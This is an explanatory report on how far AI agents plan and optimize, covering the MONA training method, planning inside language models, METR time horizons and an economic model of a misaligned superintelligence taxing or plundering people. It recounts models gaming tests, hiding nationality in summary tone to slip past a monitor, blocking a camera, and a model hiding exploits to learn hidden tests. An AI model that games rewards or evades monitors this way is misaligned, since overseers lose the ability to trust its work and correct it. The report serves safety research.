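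*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes myopic training with far-sighted approval as a remedy for some forms of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way that its designers would reject if they understood it. In a single-step hack, one bad action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user to get a good rating. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps that earn a high reward only in combination, such as blocking a sensor and then doing something the sensor would have caught. Developers usually correct the reward only after they notice a hack, but MONA targets multi-step hacks that nobody notices.

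### One real reward and one judgment

At the first step of an episode, ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ^T r_T

while MONA trains it to maximize

r₀ + A(s₀, a₀)

A is the approval reward, the overseer's judgment of how much action a₀ improves the agent's prospects. At the next step the agent receives another reward and another approval, but training does not credit them to a₀.

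Myopic training with far-sighted approval has the form of a one-step planner with a terminal value, with approval in place of γV̂(s₁). If an overseer of the take-or-wait agent understands the task and gives waiting an approval of 3.58, the agent learns to wait for a payoff 20 steps away, even though training uses γ = 0.

Farquhar and colleagues prove two general versions of this. If approval equals the value of the next state under the best policy, MONA finds the best policy. If approval equals the next state's value under an expert's policy, the agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. It can earn more, unlike an agent that imitates the expert, because it always picks the best action according to those values and the expert may not.

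MONA changes where the agent's foresight comes from. In *MONA*, their blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish "foresight-via-optimization" from "foresight-via-reward". In the first, training passes later rewards back to earlier actions, so the agent can discover strategies that no human understands. In the second, someone decides in advance how much an action helps, so training favors only strategies that make sense to that person. The agent can still surprise people, for instance by thinking of a new plan and explaining why it would work.

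It is therefore hard to assign MONA a single objective horizon. The reward for a step can't be changed by anything that happens afterward, but the overseer's prediction may cover years. The method also doesn't limit how many steps ahead the agent's network can plan.

The idea comes from Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after long thought, and takes the action with the highest estimate. An action has to look good to both the agent and the overseer, so the agent's decisions can be only as good as the weaker judge of the two. But Christiano expects mistakes to do less harm, because a careless overseer only makes the agent behave carelessly, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal may work against its designers.

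### What the agent has a reason to control

The safety argument for MONA is about which variables an agent has an incentive to control. Farquhar and colleagues draw a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it influences. The agent has an incentive to control a variable if a path of arrows runs from an action, through that variable, to a reward that counts toward that action. In ordinary training, an action influences the next state, which influences the one after that, and so on. Every later reward counts toward the action, so the agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards.

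Under MONA, only paths that end at the immediate reward or the present approval count. By the paper's Theorem 3.1, the agent therefore has an incentive to control these two and the state they depend on, but nothing later. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present action, but not by making a later reward easier to get.

The theorem is only as good as its diagram, in which later events have no influence on approval.

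### Three tasks with the same rewards

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three tasks they had designed to make multi-step hacks easy to observe. Both methods used the same rewards and approvals and differed only in whether training passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

In the first task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each stating what the code should output for some input. A second copy of the model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but its instructions did not mention how much of the problem the tests covered. The agent then wrote the code, which was scored by the share of the agent's own tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The grade for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the code's score. An ordinary agent therefore lost at most 0.1 for badly graded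 tests, and could gain far more if those tests were easy to pass.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was clearly cheating. Given a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. In ten runs of each method, ordinary training led to higher scores on the agent's own tests, but MONA led to higher scores on good tests that the agent had not written.

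In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, one of MONA's designers, why the MONA agent did not write trivial tests too, since a trivial test can be correct. Lindner answered that a grader who looked only at correctness would not push the model toward or away from trivial tests, and that the model tends not to start out writing them. The actual grader probably also favored more thorough tests, which Lindner thought was the main reason. The team did not run the experiment with a grader that ignored thoroughness. MONA removed the extra reward for easy tests, but the good tests may be due in large part to the grader's preferences.

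The second task also had two steps. The agent summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the loan based only on the summary. A monitor, another language model, penalized summaries that alluded to nationality. The researchers generated the applications so that cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. It was always correct to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

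The MONA agent reached roughly that score. The ordinary agent scored nearly perfectly, and the monitor hardly ever penalized it. The ordinary agent had hidden the nationality in the tone of its summaries. It reported a "very low debt-to-income ratio" for a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, but wrote that an English teacher with identical figures had "very little disposable income" left after expenses. When the researchers switched the nationality and kept everything else the same, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not.

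The monitor's penalty does not explain why the agent hid the nationality. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but it still used tone instead. They suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training.

The third task, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, and an episode lasts up to 50 steps. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to push in one box, but it can get more reward by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing in both. The approval comes from the value function of an agent that pushes in one box and stops.

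In this experiment, the number of steps of real reward before the approval was also varied. MONA is the one-step case of this H-step objective. With one step, the agent behaved as intended, and with a longer horizon, it learned to block the camera. The agent computes its policy by working through every step explicitly, so lengthening the horizon also makes it plan further ahead.

In the first section, an exact terminal value made search depth irrelevant. Depth matters in Camera Dropbox because the approval is based on an agent that pushes in one box, but the agent is rewarded for pushing in two. Each additional step replaces some of the overseer's judgment with the faulty reward. When a hack is harder, the horizon can be longer before the agent starts hacking, as happened when the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera.

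The approval did not have to be perfect. When the researchers added random noise to it, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. Without approval, short-horizon agents failed to solve the task, though they hacked less than agents with very noisy approval. In another test, a neural network that always blocked the camera at the start of training unlearned this under MONA, which is evidence that the method changes what training rewards and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering the hack.

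### When approval depends on the outcome

In one further experiment on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues kept the one-step optimization and changed only the source of the approval. They gave each summary to a frozen model, one that training did not change, and had it decide on the loan. The score for that decision became the approval for the summary.

Multi-step reward hacking returned. The agent learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, and the frozen model used that signal. The agent had an incentive to coordinate with the frozen model, though not with its own later self. The theorem's diagram now contained a path from the summary to the approval through a simulated decision.

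An agent that can exploit a frozen model may not need a second step of its own, which raises a question about the earlier result. To check, the researchers gave the ordinary agent's summaries to a frozen model at different points in training. Early on, the frozen model earned nearly as much from them as the agent did. By the end it earned only about half as much, so the agent had learned to read signals in its own summaries that the frozen model largely missed.

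MONA's safety therefore depends on how the overseer arrives at the approval. Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of doing it, from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer sets approval | What training can reward |
|---|---|
| predicts how well they could finish the task themselves | only steps that would help the overseer |
| predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues | steps whose value the overseer can see |
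| asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | hacks that the predictor foresees but does not report |
| finishes the task, perhaps in a simulator, and scores the result | steps that nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| has the agent finish in a simulator and scores the result | hacks that work in the simulator |
| has the agent finish in reality and scores the result | everything that ordinary training rewards |

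The main experiments used the second way, and the frozen model illustrates the fourth. A recommender comes close to the last if engineers keep retraining its predictions on the measured watch time of whole sessions. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, which would lead the overseer to reward the hack unknowingly.

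Filan suggested that overseers are safe if they do not foresee a hack's payoff, or if they foresee it and understand how the agent would get it. The danger arises when an overseer correctly expects a good result but cannot see the bad means. For example, an agent might set up a company that will clearly make a profit in some way the overseer cannot trace. Lindner agreed, but expected this to be uncommon when a person simply imagines the consequences. Lindner added that the team has no general method for choosing an approval signal that avoids the problem.

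### A reproduction with a learned overseer

In Camera Dropbox, the researchers could compute approval exactly because they knew the right behavior. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tried learned approval instead. One classifier predicted whether an action was part of the intended behavior, another predicted whether it was part of a hack, and approval was the difference between their outputs.

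Heath first confirmed the original contrast from data that DeepMind had released, without repeating the full training. The table adds the best run with a learned overseer:

| Training | Episodes with hacking | Episodes with intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary, released data | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval, released data | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, Heath's run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

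The last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, enough for about 30 full-length episodes, while the original agents had about a million. Other runs used between 768 and 3,072 steps, and most settings had only one run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. With longer training, the agent might learn the task or learn to exploit the classifiers.

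There has been little other work of this kind. Shah wrote in a comment on the blog post that the core team had moved on to other projects. Filan proposed training a Go program with approval from the value function of a strong amateur, to see how far the program could surpass the amateur. This would test how much an agent can outperform its overseer, which the theorem about expert policies does not settle. Lindner liked the idea but had no plans to run the experiment.

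### Ngo's objections

In 2020, before MONA existed, the researcher Richard Ngo argued against myopic training. One of his objections was that it demands more of the overseer. An overseer who gives approval has to predict how each action will help, whereas an ordinary overseer only has to recognize good outcomes, and the training process identifies the actions that led to them. Ngo estimated that the Go program AlphaGo would have been delayed by years or decades if its developers had needed to understand the advantages of its moves before training it to make them.

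Ngo also argued that myopic training does not in itself prevent long-term planning. If M(s, a) is the total score that an overseer gives an action, an ordinary reward function with the same optimal policy is

R = M(s, a) − γ × max over a′ of M(s′, a′)

In the take-or-wait example, the overseer's score for waiting converts to 3.58 − 0.95 × 3.77 = 0, the original reward for waiting. An agent trained on either signal may do best by working out the distant consequences of its actions.

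This argument shows that a one-step training objective need not produce an agent that thinks only one step ahead. It does not make MONA redundant, because the formula converts a careful overseer's approvals into an equally careful reward, whereas MONA is for cases where the available reward is faulty. One participant in the discussion of Ngo's argument replied that small errors in a reward can let catastrophic strategies earn high reward, while small errors in approval probably would not lead to approval of such strategies. Ngo doubted this for highly capable agents, because an overseer could train them only by predicting outcomes and judging how good they are.

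A third objection is that agents would rarely discover by accident how to tamper with their training. They would tamper because they already intended to, and Ngo thinks myopic training does little to prevent such intentions. The ordinary agents in MONA's experiments did learn to block a camera and rig their own tests without first intending to, but only in tasks built to make this easy.

Finally, an agent could manipulate the overseer through the overseer's own predictions. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda in favor of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer imagines the rest of the book, finds the imagined propaganda persuasive, and approves. If nobody could predict the book in enough detail for that, Ngo argued, the overseer also could not judge other plans that depend on details, such as which bolts a rocket will need months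 from now.

In the interview, Lindner concedes that a policy that carries out a bad long-term plan can be optimal under myopic training, but considers it much less likely that training would find one. Ngo's novelist already wants to manipulate the reader. To learn such a plan, an agent that starts without one would have to receive higher approval for the first step toward it, and a strange first step will usually look worse to the overseer than an ordinary one.

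Filan answered with a case in which each step does look better to the overseer. An AI makes chemicals, one of which is slightly intoxicating. The overseer imagines taking it, foresees feeling good and approving, and so approves now, which pushes the AI toward stronger chemicals. Lindner did not object to the logic. They disagree about how often the first step of a hack will look good for reasons that the overseer would reject on reflection, and toy tasks with known hacks provide little evidence about that.

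### Limits that the designers concede

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, agents trained with or without MONA sometimes wrote code that checked for each test input and returned the expected answer, though the penalty for long code discouraged this. MONA's protection also depends on how a step is defined. Each step must be small enough for the overseer to judge and too small to do unacceptable harm on its own. For an agent that uses a computer, Shah recommended letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that a click opens. Shah thought this was mostly safe and would likely prevent many careless mistakes.

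In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, and Shah wrote that there was not yet much serious reward hacking. Serious reward hacking has since become more common. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the AI safety institute MIRI, describes agents that often hard-code solutions to tests or exploit the tests themselves. This strengthens the case for a remedy, but MONA would not remove an agent's incentive to hard-code a solution in a single action.

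The second limit is lost performance. In the second game of a 2016 match, AlphaGo's 37th move baffled experts, who later recognized it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn. Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the example is less damaging to MONA, because commentators did not dismiss the move and people can often understand a program's odd opening moves by looking about ten moves ahead. Lindner expects MONA could still produce clearly superhuman agents, since judging a research proposal, for example, is much easier than coming up with one.

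Farquhar and colleagues also offer no guarantee against multi-step hacks, because a path to one might look best to the overseer at every step. They credit Ngo with emphasizing another problem, that an agent may have goals that differ from its reward. Such an agent could choose an action that commits its later selves to those goals, even though MONA doesn't reward it for doing so. Christiano's approval-directed agent would choose an action because it expects the overseer to approve, whereas an agent trained on approval with MONA may have other reasons for choosing it.

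## Language-model agents that write one token at a time

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its network reads the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools. Some of what it writes runs as commands, and it reads the results before it continues.

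People also use "horizon" for the length of the tasks a language-model agent can complete, measured by how long they take a person. This is different from how far ahead the agent plans and how far its objective reaches. AI companies and evaluators usually mean task length when they write about "long-horizon" ability.

### What each stage of training rewards

Training starts with next-token prediction on a huge collection of text. The model's loss, which training reduces, is a sum with one term per token:

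loss = −log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) − …

Each term in the training loss depends on the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Whatever the model predicts, its next input comes from the text as originally written. A prediction therefore cannot make later predictions easier, so there is no benefit to skewing it. In this sense, the optimization is myopic with respect to the model's outputs.

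Reinforcement learning changes that. The model now writes a whole answer, or works through a whole task, and receives a reward at the end, for example for code that passes a set of tests. Each token it writes becomes part of what it reads next, so an early choice can affect the result. One widely used method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024:

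1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. A program or another model gives each finished answer a reward R.
3. The algorithm compares each answer with the rest of its group by computing its advantage, (R − group average) / (group standard deviation).
4. Training makes every token in an answer more likely if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose two of eight answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Every token of a correct answer gets the same credit, including those in any false start the model later abandoned. It takes many answers for training to distinguish which choices helped.

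GRPO uses no discounting and no value function. In the earlier cases, distant outcomes usually influenced the present decision through a value estimate. GRPO instead uses the actual result once the answer is finished. The first token of a 30,000-token answer gets full credit for an outcome 30,000 steps later.

Other methods do learn a value function. PPO, which trained the pole-balancing agents in the first section, usually trains one alongside the language model to estimate the final reward from an unfinished answer. If the estimate rises from 0.25 to 0.60 when the model finds the right approach, the tokens at that point get extra credit. Without discounting, PPO has the same objective horizon as GRPO. The value function only helps assign credit during training, and the finished model normally writes without it.

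In both methods, the objective ends with the task only if the reward does not depend on expected or actual consequences after the task. A reward based on human ratings can work like MONA's approval, since a rater may prefer a piece of advice because of what they expect it to lead to next year.

### Does next-token training make a model short-sighted?

Two participants in an online discussion disagreed about this for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. One argued that GPT-3 has a horizon of effectively one token but probably learns to plan ahead anyway, because thinking about the rest of a sentence helps to predict the next word.

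Suppose the text "Someone who handles financial records is" continues with "an accountant" 70% of the time and "a bookkeeper" 30% of the time. The best prediction for the next token is then 70% "an" and 30% "a". To compute these probabilities, the model has to estimate which noun will follow, although its score depends only on the article.

The other participant proposed removing the nonsense word "jrzxd" from the training text, inserting long runs of it in the middle of random sentences, and testing whether the model predicts it more often than its actual frequency justifies. A model that did this would incur a loss now in exchange for a run of easy predictions later. This participant expected that behavior from an agent trained with a value function, but not from GPT-3, because nothing in GPT-3's training makes future reward influence its present output.

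The first participant doubted that the test had much to do with planning, because a model could learn that odd words tend to repeat. They also pointed out that human authors plan, so a model that predicts human text has to imitate the products of planning. A model that predicts the moves of a tree-searching chess program would be an even clearer example.

They were mostly arguing about different horizons. The nonsense-word test checks whether a model sacrifices one prediction to improve another, which would require a longer objective horizon. Predicting "an" requires a longer planning horizon, but the model doesn't have to sacrifice one prediction for another.

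Later tokens can also shape earlier computation in a way that neither of them discussed. While processing a token, the network stores intermediate results, which it can read again at every later token. When training corrects an error at token 50, it also adjusts how the network processes tokens 1 to 49. Each prediction is scored on one token, but training also adjusts the computation behind it to reduce the loss on all later tokens in the same stretch of text.

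### Training without signals from later tokens

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) measures how much this matters. It distinguishes two reasons why a network's state at one token might be useful later. In "pre-caching", the network computes something that helps with later tokens but not the present one. With "breadcrumbs", what helps with the present token happens to help later as well.

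To separate them, Wu and colleagues trained models while preventing losses on later tokens from adjusting earlier computation. These models can still use the stored results of that computation, but training never adjusts those results to help with later tokens. The researchers call this myopic training, and they call the difference in loss between myopic and ordinary models the "myopia gap".

The first experiment used an artificial task designed to reward pre-caching. At each position, a small network sees a random number x and a switch. If the switch is off, the network has to output x. If it is on, the network has to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. It helps to compute each sine when its number arrives, because computing ten at once is hard for such a small network. Depending on how often the switch was on, the scaled error was between 0.003 and 0.096 for the ordinary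 models and between 0.97 and 1.26 for the myopic models. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26. The ordinary model computed the sines in advance even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, so that each sine had less than a 10% chance of being useful.

The gap was much smaller on natural text. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, so the myopic model gave the correct token about 11% less probability on a typical prediction. A version that could see only the current token had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing the earlier text. At this size, most of what a model stores for later seems to be breadcrumbs.

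A second experiment continued training existing models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap grew with model size. Wu and colleagues conclude that larger models prepare for the future in a way that small ones cannot.

The myopia gap measures how much preparing for later tokens improves predictions, not how many tokens ahead a model plans. A model with a small gap can still plan. Myopic training would not penalize a model for working out the noun "accountant" before writing "an", because doing so helps it predict the current token.

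### Plans inside the network

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported direct evidence of planning. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added a second line ending in "starving rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was active inside the network before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers altered such representations, both the rhyme word and the words leading up to it changed.

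That second effect matters because an observer can often predict what a model will write without the model having planned it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A decoder could predict many of its future tokens, but counting takes no planning. They count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation that causes it to write a particular later word and also causes it to write a context in which the word fits. They call these conditions forward and backward planning.

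They tested both in Qwen-3, a family of open models, with sentences like the one about the accountant. All the models usually got "a" right, but only the largest model they analyzed in detail, with 14 billion parameters, reliably got "an" right. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". In similar sentences about counting, models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

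Hanna and Ameisen found features (patterns of activity with a recognizable meaning) in the networks that represent the planned noun. Switching these features off made the models worse at choosing "an". Making them five times as strong greatly improved the models' performance on sentences they had got wrong. The effect was much weaker when the researchers held the network's other features fixed, which suggests that the noun features act partly through other features that select the article.

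This is a plan for the next two words. The Qwen models planned much less over a whole line of verse. The larger ones completed more than half of their couplets with a correct rhyme and often identified a rhyme in advance, but they seldom chose the earlier words to lead up to it.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on the same kind of couplet. In the largest models of each family, a simple decoder could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break, on average eight tokens before the rhyme word. To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced the network's state at the line break with the state from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63% of samples in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in any other model, including one with 70 billion parameters. Those models kept using the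 last word of the first line, which is enough to find a rhyme at the end of the second.

The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, with results between 40% and 90%. The replacement test shows only that the rhyme changed, which Hanna and Ameisen call forward planning. Their definition of planning also requires Gemma to choose the words before the rhyme to suit it.

On general text outside poetry, Ma and Rui's decoder was less accurate for tokens further ahead, and at eight tokens it was no better than guessing from how common each token is. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports a similar drop when two models generated random samples, although the models' future tokens became much more predictable as the samples accumulated. A model settling into a pattern could become more predictable without planning further ahead.

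Decoding is also ambiguous when it recovers several possible futures. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites evidence that models retain information about correct continuations they don't use. The network may have computed where each option leads, or it may represent only the current situation, from which the decoder has learned to reconstruct the options.

These experiments cover models much smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, and two of the studies found that signs of planning increase with size. The experiments also examine only the computation that precedes a single token, while current agents often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they act. If we count each command as an action, that reasoning is part of the agent's planning, and it can cover many more steps than the network plans internally. A model that plans only two words ahead internally can write a twenty-step plan,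 reread it and follow it. People can monitor written plans, but Hanna and Ameisen warn that unwritten planning could let a model scheme without alerting its monitors. This is the main safety reason to study unwritten planning.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produced the best-known measure of long-horizon ability. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time.

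METR first pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent several times on each task. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, the chance of success is 80% at t = h/4, so a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of 10 hours.

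A model can't necessarily do every task shorter than its horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons have grown quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) of METR describes predicting in January that the longest horizon would grow from about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, to about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

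The interval was so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, only 31 took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. It later warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. The estimates had also become more sensitive to modeling choices. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing one modeling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

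In November, METR published results on longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

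The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3.

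Successive doublings of the time horizon also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily more difficult beyond that. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

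The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR's standard tasks are self-contained and have results that a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

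### Why task length is neither search depth nor objective

According to METR, a time horizon of 40 hours measures a task's difficulty. It doesn't mean that a model works for 40 hours or looks 40 hours ahead. METR also says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. One reason is that they take fewer actions, often writing in one go a program that a person would build step by step.

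METR's example of a typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. An agent can do this by trying something, reading the error message and trying again. It needs to remember well what it has tried, but it could hardly plan the whole repair in advance, since most of the problems are still hidden. An agent that plans one fix at a time could therefore have the same time horizon as one that plans ten at a time. METR does exclude work that takes long only because there is a lot of it, so it counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

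Task length is just as uninformative about how far ahead an agent's objective extends. METR's score depends on whether the finished work passes, so an agent that wants only to complete the task and one that also hopes to influence events a year later would have the same time horizon if they did equally good work. An agent could also care about the distant future but be unable to finish a ten-minute task.

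Task length can still affect the objective horizon indirectly, through training. When a model fails every attempt at a task, every advantage in GRPO is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. As models become able to complete longer tasks, developers can train on them, which lengthens the stretch over which actions get credit for results. A long time horizon makes long training episodes practical but does not show that a developer has used them.

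### Safety assessments based on long tasks

METR prioritizes time-horizon evaluations used to assess the risks of autonomous AI. Kinniment and colleagues present their results as evidence about whether AI could speed up AI research. Task length suits this purpose because the concern is what models can do, regardless of their goals.

Even for that purpose, it is not enough evidence on its own. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two METR tests of judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Choosing a research direction also takes judgment, and success may take months to confirm, so strong results on week-long programming tasks might not carry over to it.

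An assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release provides some evidence about objectives as well. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon in June, but found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. It had detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent setup, although it noted that the prompts could also affect the rate. (OpenAI reviewed and approved the published summary.)

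In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. An exploit in an intermediate submission helps the model only if it later uses the information, so the first case looks like a multi-step hack of the kind MONA is meant to prevent. It suggests the model was pursuing a result several steps away but still within the task, though an agent with aims beyond the task would also have had a reason to pass the tests.

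## Whether a short horizon makes a powerful agent prey on others

According to an argument from economics, if an agent is strong enough to take whatever it wants, caring about the future may stop it from taking everything today. By contrast, people who fear that AI agents will seek power usually see a long objective horizon as the danger.

### Roving and stationary bandits

Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) starts from a puzzle about China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his subjects heavily, yet most of them apparently preferred him to the roving bandits he fought, who robbed people and moved on.

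Olson argues that a roving bandit gains nothing by leaving people anything, and people who expect to lose everything produce very little. A stationary bandit will rob the same people again next year, so he collects more in the long run if he takes only part of their income and leaves them a reason to work and invest.

An autocrat also gains by spending money on his subjects. If he collects a third of any extra income as taxes, he gains most by spending on peace and other public goods until the last dollar adds only three dollars to the country's income. Olson calls this stake in the country's income an "encompassing interest". McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, also prove that a democratic majority that earns income in the market takes less for itself than an autocrat would, because it loses more when the economy shrinks.

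Olson's autocrat is as greedy as the roving bandit and sets the tax rate that brings in the most revenue. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

This restraint disappears if the ruler stops caring about later years. An autocrat who wants only to get through the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than a year's taxes on it, and by refusing to pay his debts. If he has no reason to care about future output, he becomes a roving bandit. Olson thinks this is why subjects could sincerely wish their king a long life. Olson writes that his model assumes "an indefinitely long planning horizon", but in this report's terms his argument concerns the objective horizon, because it doesn't depend on how many years of moves the ruler works out in advance.

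### A superintelligence that collects taxes

One economist has applied this reasoning to a misaligned superintelligence, an AI that is far more capable than people and gives no weight to their welfare. The AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. The economist removes people's protections from the model one at a time.

At first, while governments can still punish the AI, it trades for the zinc, as long as people would lose less by punishing a theft than by tolerating it.

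In the next case, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals control the neighboring areas. People threaten to permanently move part of their production to a rival if the AI ever takes everything. The AI can prevent the move by taking less.

In the third case, people have no rival to flee to. The AI can still tax them, leaving just enough that they keep producing.

Rivalry and monopoly lead to the same condition. Let g be what the AI gets by grabbing everything, x what it gets in each period of restraint, and y what it gets in each period after a grab, when people have fled or produce less. Restraint forever is worth x/(1−γ) and grabbing is worth g + γy/(1−γ), so restraint pays if

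γ ≥ (g − x)/(g − y)

How long an agent lasts does not determine how much weight it gives to later rewards. An agent that runs forever with a discount factor of γ = 0.5 gives a reward ten steps away about a thousandth of the weight it gives an immediate one. The economist expects a superintelligence to be patient enough because it has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future, but neither fact determines its discount factor.

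In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take from people and no long-term stake in them. People can respond by producing only what they need to live, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance and wait for delivery. Suppose a delivery is worth 10 to the AI, and it could gain 6 by ignoring people and doing something else. The AI pays if it values the later delivery at least 0.6 times as much as an immediate one.

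This last case does not require repeated dealings, but the AI's objective must still extend to the time of delivery, because an agent that maximized only its immediate reward would never pay first.

People are worse off in each case than in the one before. The economist concludes that total plunder happens only if enforcement, escape and patience all fail at once. Outcomes short of total plunder can still be very bad, since they include slavery under an owner who provides food and medicine because healthy slaves produce more.

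### Tax or plunder

A numerical example shows which horizon the argument depends on. Suppose an agent can either plunder a society once for a reward of 100, leaving nothing, or tax it for 10 a period, which leaves plunder possible later. With g = 100, x = 10 and y = 0, the condition above becomes γ ≥ 0.9.

| Agent | γ | Best score if it taxes now | Score if it plunders now | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
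| searches one step, no terminal value | 0.95 | 10 | 100 | plunders at once |
| searches one step, exact terminal value | 0.95 | 200 | 100 | taxes forever |
| searches two steps and replans, no terminal value | 0.95 | 105 | 100 | taxes forever |
| fixed end after ten periods, searches to the end | 0.95 | 137 | 100 | taxes nine times, then plunders |
| unlimited search | 0.5 | 60 | 100 | plunders at once |

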